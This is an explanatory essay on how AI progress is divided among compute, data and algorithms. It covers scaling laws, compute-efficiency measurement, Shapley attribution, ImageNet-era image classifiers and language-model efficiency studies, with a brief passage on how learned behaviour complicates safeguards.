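# Data, algorithms and recent AI progress, and what fragile image classifiers imply for safeguards

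## Compute, data and algorithms, and how their shares are measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Most well-known AI systems use it, including chatbots and programs that label photographs. These systems have improved quickly since 2012, and researchers usually attribute the improvement to three inputs: compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system; data, the examples it learns from; and algorithms, the methods that turn the other two into a working system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both list these three. The 2026 report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that datasets grow about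 2.5-fold. Researchers disagree about how much each input has contributed to better performance, partly because the common methods of measurement do not separate the three.

AlexNet and Chinchilla illustrate the inputs. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012, sorts photographs into categories. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. It learned from 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet, a public collection, and its training took about 4.7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations (FLOP), according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, predicts text. It is a transformer, which relates each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage to the tokens before it. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it learned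 from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

### How a model learns

Before training, a model's parameters hold more or less random values and its outputs are useless. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. The model processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures its errors. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The training program then calculates the gradient, which lists how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next examples. Attackers can do the same calculation on the pixels of a picture to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so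 that a model gets them wrong.

The architecture is the arrangement of calculations applied to an input. The optimiser is the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, takes a step proportional to the gradient, while the widely used Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Developers also choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

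Training compute is fairly simple to count. A language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND. For Chinchilla this gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 1.25 million times the figure for AlexNet.

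Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, for instance with sample answers or rewards for correct solutions. Most measurements of progress concern pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, dataset size or compute grows. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates from the published exponent that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and that halving the loss takes around 10,000 times as many parameters. The finding is valuable because the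 curve is regular enough for a developer to fit it to small training runs and forecast the result of a large one.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the relationship in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula, which the field calls the Chinchilla law, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the three terms. E is a floor that comes from the unpredictability of language itself, since nobody can be certain of a stranger's next word. The term with N is the cost of a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the term with D is the cost of too little text. Because compute is roughly 6ND, a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more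 data, and the formula identifies the best compromise.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and four times the data. Chinchilla performed better on a large range of tasks. Both models used the same compute, so the gain came from dividing it better between model size and data.

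*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions give different slopes. The Chinchilla law also assumes that a model is trained on each token only once. When Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on repeated text, each further pass did more damage than the last, and the damage was greater in larger models. Yet the best use of a large compute budget was still a large model with few passes. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes reached a perplexity of 20.44, while one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached 17.73. (Perplexity is another expression of the loss, and lower is better.) The value of additional data thus depends on the model, which makes it harder to give each input its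 own share of the credit.

### The compute efficiency gain

Researchers put improvements on a common scale by converting them into compute savings. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 10^19, the new method has a compute efficiency gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C) such that training with the new method on compute C/f(C) matches training with the old method on compute C.

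"Effective compute" is the compute actually used multiplied by the efficiency gain, which gives the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute required to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 25. Together these give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, an estimate they presented as speculative. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, about 80% of the rise came from compute and 20% from efficiency. All the image classifiers in their comparison were trained on ImageNet, so the factor of 25 excludes gains from better data.

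Erdil and Besiroglu show that the estimated pace of progress can vary by around a factor of ten with the choice of performance target. They point out that early models would have passed an easy target with more compute alone, but that any realistic amount might not have been enough for a hard one.

Scale raises a related difficulty. Suppose that the old method's loss, above the floor, falls as aC^(−p) and the new method's as bC^(−q). Setting the two losses equal gives

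f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the gain is constant. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues found this second pattern when they compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The gain was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. A developer who adopts such a design once and then only buys more chips will see measured "efficiency" rise every year. A series of ever larger transformers of one particular type would appear to gain about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no growth when measured against an ordinary transformer. The experiments used small models, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations, but the dependence on the reference point follows from how the gain is defined. Other studies set scale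 aside for practical reasons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes an equal gain at every scale because there were too few data to test anything else.

### What the remainder contains

Compute is comparatively easy to count, so many studies subtract its contribution and call the rest algorithmic progress. The clearest case is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the Chinchilla law, replaces the parameter count N and token count D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fits the result to models from 2012 to 2023. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality. If developers in 2022 removed spam and duplicates that developers in 2018 had left in, the model learned more from each token, and the formula counts that gain as algorithmic progress. Ho and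 colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

Estimates that give data its own share can still leave out data quality. Erdil and Besiroglu measure data by the number of images, so a well-labelled collection counts the same as a badly labelled one of equal size.

Beren Millidge objected to the practice in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and asked for three separate terms. His best example compares two open language models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. He writes that their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to larger datasets that match the tested skills more closely. Millidge concedes that he argues from experience, without detailed evidence. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, nevertheless now accepts much of this view.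 In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, he writes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress" for everything that reduces the compute needed for a given capability, whether through algorithms or data. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense then covers only better architectures, optimisers and training methods.

The remainder also includes some compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so the teacher's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. Text that one model generates to train another raises the same problem, and there is no agreed rule for whether to count it as data or attribute it to the algorithms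 that produced it.

A direct way to separate the effects of data and algorithms is to vary one and keep the other fixed. Loss is a poor measure for this comparison because it measures how well a model predicts a particular collection of text, which gives an advantage to models trained on similar text. The comparison needs a common test of abilities, though the choice of test also favours some kinds of data over others.

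### Dividing a joint gain

Even a controlled experiment does not by itself determine how much of an improvement is due to the model and how much to the data. In a hypothetical test, an old model trained on old data scores 40 points. The new model with the old data scores 50, the old model with the new data scores 55, and the new model with the new data scores 75. Changing only the model adds 10 points and changing only the data adds 15, but changing both adds 35. The extra 10 points appear only when both change, perhaps because the new model can learn from material in the new data that the old one could not use.

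The credit then depends on the order in which one makes the changes:

| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then data | 10 (from 40 to 50) | 25 (from 50 to 75) |
| Data first, then model | 20 (from 55 to 75) | 15 (from 40 to 55) |
| Average of both orders | 15 | 20 |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint product among contributors. It gives data 57% of the gain and the model 43%. With three inputs there are six possible orders, and Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six to divide the credit for progress in image classification. The method is attractive because the shares add up to the whole and two inputs with the same effects receive the same credit.

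The method is still a convention, however. A developer who replaced only the data in this example would gain 15 points, not 20, and one who already had the new model would gain 25. The method also requires all four scores, which are rarely available for past models. Developers release new models trained on new data, and hardly anyone trains a current architecture on text from 2019. Studies of past models fill the gaps with predictions from a fitted formula, so the accuracy of their shares depends on the formula.

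Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their joint effect as well as understate it. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the joint gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. For *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained both old and new models on both old and new data. They found yearly gains of 1.24-fold for models and 1.51-fold for data, which multiply to 1.87-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold.

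### Learned behaviour and safeguards

Where a system's abilities come from also affects how people can constrain it. A symbolic safeguard is an explicit rule or logical formula that a machine checks. A procedural safeguard requires a sequence of steps, such as testing, review or sign-off, before or during use. A legal safeguard is a duty or prohibition in law, which may bind developers and users or serve as an instruction for the AI system to follow.

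Formal rules, tests and regulation are easier to apply when a system's behaviour is written down. The expert systems of earlier decades largely met this condition, because specialists and programmers set down their reasoning as code, and a reviewer could find the rule responsible for a decision. Millidge compares present practice with that era, in that developers again pay experts, but for examples of their reasoning, which training turns into parameters. The resulting model may act as the experts would, but it has no rule that anyone can inspect. A formal rule that a vehicle must stop for pedestrians still relies on a learned classifier to recognise a pedestrian. Tests cover only the cases that the testers thought of, and a regulator who demands the reason for a decision may receive billions of parameters instead of an explanation.

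More compute or a better optimiser would not make those numbers any more readable, so how credit is divided among compute, data and algorithms does not determine whether a model can be inspected, though it does affect where an inspector should look. If Millidge is right about Qwen3 and Llama 2, a reviewer who compared only their architectures would find little to explain their difference in ability, and would have to examine the training data.

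## Image recognition after ImageNet

Image recognition has unusually good records for comparing data, compute and algorithms. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed to label photographs from ImageNet, and the organisers scored every entry the same way. The main studies of the contest date from 2022 or earlier, but researchers later applied much the same methods to language models.

### The collection and the contest

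ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, gathered candidate pictures through search engines, and paid online workers to check them. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, an average of about 650 per category. An earlier collection, TinyImages, was larger, with 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had verified their labels by hand.

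The annual contest used 1,000 of the categories. PASCAL VOC, the contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories in 2010, and the first ImageNet contest had 1,461,406. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million of these and then labelled test pictures whose correct labels the organisers kept back. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. (Top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, counts only the best guess.)

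The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error rates in the ImageNet classification contest as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The organisers retired the contest after 2017 because there was little improvement left to measure.

### What AlexNet changed

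The large drop in error in 2012 came from AlexNet. Its best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features, had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives enough detail to separate, at least roughly, what the design, the processors and the images contributed.

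Much of AlexNet's design was decades old. Kunihiko Fukushima published a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1980, and by 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using such networks to read handwritten digits. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating the gradient, came into use in the 1980s. The newer parts mostly made a large network quicker to train or less likely to memorise its training pictures. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network of such units learned six times faster than one with the older S-shaped response. Dropout switches off half the units in certain layers at random during each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. The team also cropped and mirrored the pictures, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar.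 Without this step the network overfitted badly, learning the training pictures too closely to do well on new ones.

Graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw computer graphics, supplied the compute. They perform many multiplications at once, and a convolutional network consists mostly of multiplications. Training took five to six days on two consumer cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. This limited the size of the network, so the team divided it between the cards. Its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

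The same paper also includes a small experiment on data. A single AlexNet trained on the contest pictures had a top-5 error of 18.2%. A similar network with one more layer, trained first on all 15 million pictures ImageNet then contained and afterwards on the contest pictures, had an error of 16.6%. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary AlexNets gave 16.4%, the figure in the textbook's list, and adding two networks with the larger training set lowered the error to 15.3%. Training on about twelve times as many pictures therefore improved a single network roughly as much as averaging five networks did, although the extra layer makes the comparison imperfect.

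Looking back in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks but called the labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". The contest results support a more qualified claim. Entrants had been able to use the pictures since 2010, yet the best system of the older kind was still wrong on about a quarter of them in 2012. The images helped a large network far more than its competitors, and training that network required GPUs, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit among the data, the network and the hardware.

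### Wissner-Gross's case for datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay published by Edge in 2016, that data matters more than algorithms. For each of six well-known advances, he compared how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 |
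| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 0 |
| Watson's victory in the quiz *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents, mainly reference works, 1 |
| GoogLeNet's near-human image classification, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
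| DeepMind's player of 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor, because suitable published algorithms often go unused until somebody assembles the data that show how well they work.

Wissner-Gross chose only six cases, all from the most publicised AI successes of thirty years. This selection excludes datasets that led to nothing and algorithms that succeeded immediately but never became famous. He also dates algorithms and data by different rules. He counts an algorithm's age from its earliest ancestor but the age of Watson's documents from their last update, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, was by then ten years old. He counts GoogLeNet as a 25-year-old algorithm because it was a convolutional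 network, although its particular architecture was new in 2014. If the algorithm and the data were both dated by their latest version, GoogLeNet would be newer than its data.

Hardware is a further difficulty. If chips double in efficiency every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, they improve about 5,800-fold in the 25 years between the first item in GoogLeNet's row and GoogLeNet itself. An algorithm that needs more compute than people can afford when it is invented will look old by the time it succeeds, regardless of when the data becomes available. Wissner-Gross mentions hardware only in passing, saying that developers then optimise the rediscovered algorithm for it. Krizhevsky and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the disappointments of the 1980s to a shortage of both labelled data and computation.

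A short interval between dataset and breakthrough may also arise because people build datasets for methods that already look promising. Google gathered its translation text in the year of its success, for a statistical method known to need a lot of it. The Arcade Learning Environment was likewise a test bed for programs that learn to play games. ImageNet is the best counterexample, because its builders began when most vision researchers distrusted neural networks, and the dataset then helped to change their minds. But ImageNet also counts against the stronger form of the thesis, because the winning error fell from 16.4% to 2.25% in the five years after AlexNet on essentially the same training pictures.

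Wissner-Gross also wrote that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standardised examinations or write long creative works within a few years. Language models later did both, but they were transformers, a design published in 2017, and they used vastly more compute. This fits his view that data mattered, but does not support the idea that the necessary algorithms and hardware already existed in 2016.

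He also suggested that the problem of making AI friendly might be easier to solve with friendly datasets than with friendly algorithms, but he did not describe what a friendly dataset would contain. Developers now do something similar with the sample answers they use in post-training. But good examples do not determine what a model will do with unusual inputs. The classifiers trained on ImageNet learned from labels that people had checked, yet changing a picture in ways too small for people to notice can still fool them.

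### The same network with 300 million images

A better test of the value of data is to change the dataset and keep the architecture. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, observed that over five years processors had become more powerful and models larger, while the largest training set in common use had stayed at about a million pictures. They had access to JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels using web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

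The team trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, on these pictures for two months on 50 GPUs, and then trained it further on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone, a modest gain from some 250 times as many pictures. In object detection, where a system must also locate the objects, the standard score rose from 34.3 to 37.4. Training on subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures showed that performance rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount.

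The gain also depended on the network's depth. In object detection, a 50-layer network gained 1.87 points from the larger dataset, and a 152-layer network gained 3. The number of categories made little difference, since 30 million pictures with all 18,000 labels gave only a slightly better result than 30 million with about 1,000. More than a tenth of ImageNet's validation pictures had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, which could have inflated the scores, but the scores hardly changed when Sun and colleagues removed those pictures.

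The networks had the same architecture but used different amounts of compute. The one trained on both collections ran for 40 million steps and the one trained only on ImageNet for 5 million, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training. However, the team believed that their figures underestimated the value of data, because they had time for only four passes through the large dataset and chose their settings from experience with much smaller ones.

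Training first on a very large collection of images and then on ImageNet became common. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) surveys several later projects that did this with JFT-300M or pictures from Instagram. Outside researchers could not download either collection, so the leading systems no longer had the shared training set that had made the ImageNet contest so informative.

### The same images with better networks

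Hernandez and Brown instead kept the ImageNet pictures and changed the network. They measured how much compute each of 15 published designs, mostly in open-source versions, needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated the compute for a run by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed seven years earlier, which is a halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the hardware about 11 times more efficient.

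The later networks reduced calculation in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the pictures than AlexNet but more than twice the calculation per pass, so it used 4.3 times less calculation overall. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer passes and 5.5 times less calculation in each, or 25 times less overall. EfficientNet's advantage came mostly from needing 22 times fewer passes. The causes Hernandez and Brown name include layers with fewer connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training), shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers, automated searches for good architectures, and a better choice of model size. They ran only a few experiments to isolate these causes, and relied partly on the designers' own accounts of what had helped.

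The factor of 44 depends on details of the measurement. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. A smoother learning-rate schedule often improved the newer models' measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little effect on their final accuracy.

Even so, Hernandez and Brown thought that their figure of 44 might strongly understate progress. Their measurement starts from the first system to reach a given accuracy, so it omits the progress that made that accuracy possible. No system before AlexNet could match it, and enlarging the older systems until they did might have taken an enormous amount of compute. In the board game Go, for example, they estimated that enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to the strength of AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times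 as much compute as AlphaGo used. Their reasoning is sound, but nobody can observe the missing factor, and it grows without limit if the old method is poor enough. They also pointed out that AlexNet's developers had tuned it for its own level of accuracy, while the developers of later networks had aimed higher.

The choice of target accuracy also matters. Using a fitted formula, Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that the compute requirement halves every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and every 0.67 months for 88%. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 17 months for the accuracy of ResNet-50, almost the same as for the lower accuracy of AlexNet. Two targets are too few to settle the matter, especially as both were well below the best accuracy of the time.

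### A model of about a hundred vision systems

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to the published results of about a hundred systems, which avoided the need for a fixed target. They used at most three systems from any paper. They left out re-implementations of older designs, which may benefit from newer software, and designs found by automated search, which may scale differently. Few developers had reported their training compute, so most of the compute figures are estimates based on architecture, dataset size and number of passes.

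The formula treats top-1 accuracy P as a product:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × log(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × log(number of images)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, a system with plenty of compute and too few images still performs poorly, as does one with plenty of images and too little compute. The terms with the year represent improvements in algorithms. a₁ measures how much better systems become each year at using compute, and b₁ measures how much better they become at using data.

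The logarithms are natural, so with the fitted values of 0.159 for a₁ and 0.154 for a₂, a year's progress in algorithms is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. That is a doubling roughly every eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This interval is very wide, ranging from the equivalent of an eightfold increase in compute every year to an increase of about 40%. It includes Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months.

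The estimate of b₁ was not distinguishable from zero, so the fit shows no clear improvement in the use of data. This is consistent with the finding that EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes, because Erdil and Besiroglu count only distinct images as data. In their formula, making fewer passes through the same images saves compute.

Epoch AI, the institute where both worked, summarised the result as roughly 45% of progress from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. These shares are Shapley values, and they vary a good deal with the systems compared:

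| Systems compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | same amount of data |
| AlexNet and ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network from 2016, was trained on the standard ImageNet set, as AlexNet was, so data can't explain any of the difference between them. ViT-e, a later and much larger image transformer, had a far bigger training set, and data's share of the difference is correspondingly higher. The overall figure of 10% thus reflects a period in which most researchers did not enlarge their datasets, and it would be a poor guide to what they could have gained by doing so. It is also the least certain of the three figures. The data terms were so hard to estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu had to build in an assumption that they were probably small, because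 some of the resampled fits gave unrealistic values without it.

Research on language models has since cast doubt on two simplifications in the formula. First, it assumes that a year of algorithmic progress is worth the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains depend on scale, which suggests that a rate fitted to systems of one size may not hold for larger ones. Second, the formula counts images without accounting for their quality. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer data contributed more per year than newer models, which shows that a count of examples can miss much of what data contributes. Their experiment used text, so it does not correct the shares for image recognition.

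## Efficiency gains in language models, 2012 to 2025

Language models never had a contest like ImageNet's, in which every entrant used the same training set and one organiser scored the results. Researchers measuring their progress must either collect scores from hundreds of papers or retrain old designs. Collected scores suggest that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Retraining experiments give a similar rate for the largest models and a much slower one for small models. Researchers have not yet used either method to measure how much of the gain came from better training text.

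### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues adapted the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, including 25 that they evaluated themselves, and kept the 231 for which they knew the publication date, parameter count, number of training tokens and test loss. They then dropped about 50 of these by using at most three models from any one paper. The test texts came from WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, two collections of Wikipedia articles, and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text.

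Their formula adds the passage of time to the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L, N and D are again the loss, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and α and β are fitted exponents, but A and B now have separate values for each test collection. Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants a and b measure how quickly the errors shrink with time when N and D stay the same. The Chinchilla law's floor, E, is missing because the scores were too noisy to estimate it from, and including it hardly changed the results.

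Lowering the error at a fixed size has the same effect as enlarging the model or dataset. The effective number of parameters therefore grows at a yearly rate of a/α, and the effective number of tokens at b/β. The fitted values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which give rates of about 0.06 and 0.90. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to 0.96, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6, each year, doubling every 8.7 months. The published median, from repeated fits to resampled data, is 8.4 months.

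### Why the intervals differ

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula. Some allowed progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data, some gave each test collection its own exponents, and some let the exponents change over time. They judged each version by how well it predicted the performance of a model left out of the fit. Several did almost equally well, so the team chose among them partly for convenience.

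| Version | Median halving time in months | 95% interval in months |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Preferred formula with a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Ten best formulas, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |

The interval for the preferred formula covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of models. Pooling ten formulas adds uncertainty about which formula is right, which widens the interval, mostly toward faster gains. The preferred formula gives a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and about 6-fold, while the pooled estimate ranges from 1.6-fold to more than 200-fold. The upper end is implausible, but the scores alone cannot exclude it.

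The main difficulty is that developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. A model from 2022 usually differs from one published in 2016 in both, so a formula that attributes more of the improvement to the date and less to scale fits about as well as one that does the reverse. The same problem affects the split between a and b. Neither is distinguishable from zero on its own, but in resampled fits a high value of one goes with a low value of the other, and their combined effect was positive in about 95% of cases.

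As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched well-known earlier ones with less compute. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) halved every 5.9 months, and the compute needed to match Megatron-LM (2019) halved every 14.9 months. The choice of target thus changes the rate by a factor of 2.5, as it had for image classifiers.

### Compute's share and the place of data quality

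If the estimated rate held throughout 2014 to 2023, better software would have had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. The compute used grew roughly a million-fold over those years, which would account for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues treat this calculation with caution because no pair of models in their collection shows a software gain of even 10,000-fold.

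They also used Shapley values, the averaging method described earlier, to divide up the improvement from one model to another for particular pairs of models. The table shows three of these pairs. An RNN is a recurrent neural network, the older design that the LSTM improved.

| Models compared | More parameters | More tokens | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
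| RNN (2012) and GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Across all pairs, Ho and colleagues credit 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is smaller for later pairs. They attribute the decline mainly to faster growth in spending on compute, because the fitted rate of algorithmic progress did not fall after the transformer appeared.

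In these shares, additional tokens count towards compute, while better text counts as better use of data. In the fit, the effective number of tokens grows 2.5-fold a year and the effective number of parameters only 6%, so nearly all of the estimated algorithmic progress comes from better use of data. Better text would produce this pattern, but so would an architecture or optimiser that learned more from each token. The fit barely determines the split between a and b, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

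The remainder also includes changes that have little to do with training efficiency. For example, newer models can use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts might be 10% to 60% as large as the drop from everything they called algorithmic progress.

### Benchmarks and differences between developers

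Loss on Wikipedia articles is a narrow measure of what current models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and others published in December 2025, instead combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, so two models that never took the same test can still have a place on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests. The resulting estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those from loss, though broadly consistent with them. A likely reason is that benchmarks also reward post-training and training material that resembles the test questions, which matter much less for predicting Wikipedia text.

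Estimates that cover every stage of training tend to be higher still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3.5-fold a year by Parker Whitfill and others and tenfold a year by Ho, compared with threefold for pretraining alone.

All these figures are averages for the field, and developers differ widely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the differences from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

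ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79, enough to take a model from 30% to about 49%. Any other effect can be converted into compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. Models from the last of the three periods in the study had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and the same type of developer, which corresponds to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. However, the effect for the middle period was 0.70, so the whole gain came between the first period and the second. A smooth yearly rate would misrepresent it.

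The developer terms vary much more. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile of the major developers' range were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Part of this spread is probably noise, since any unexplained rise of 0.79 in log-odds counts as a tenfold gain.

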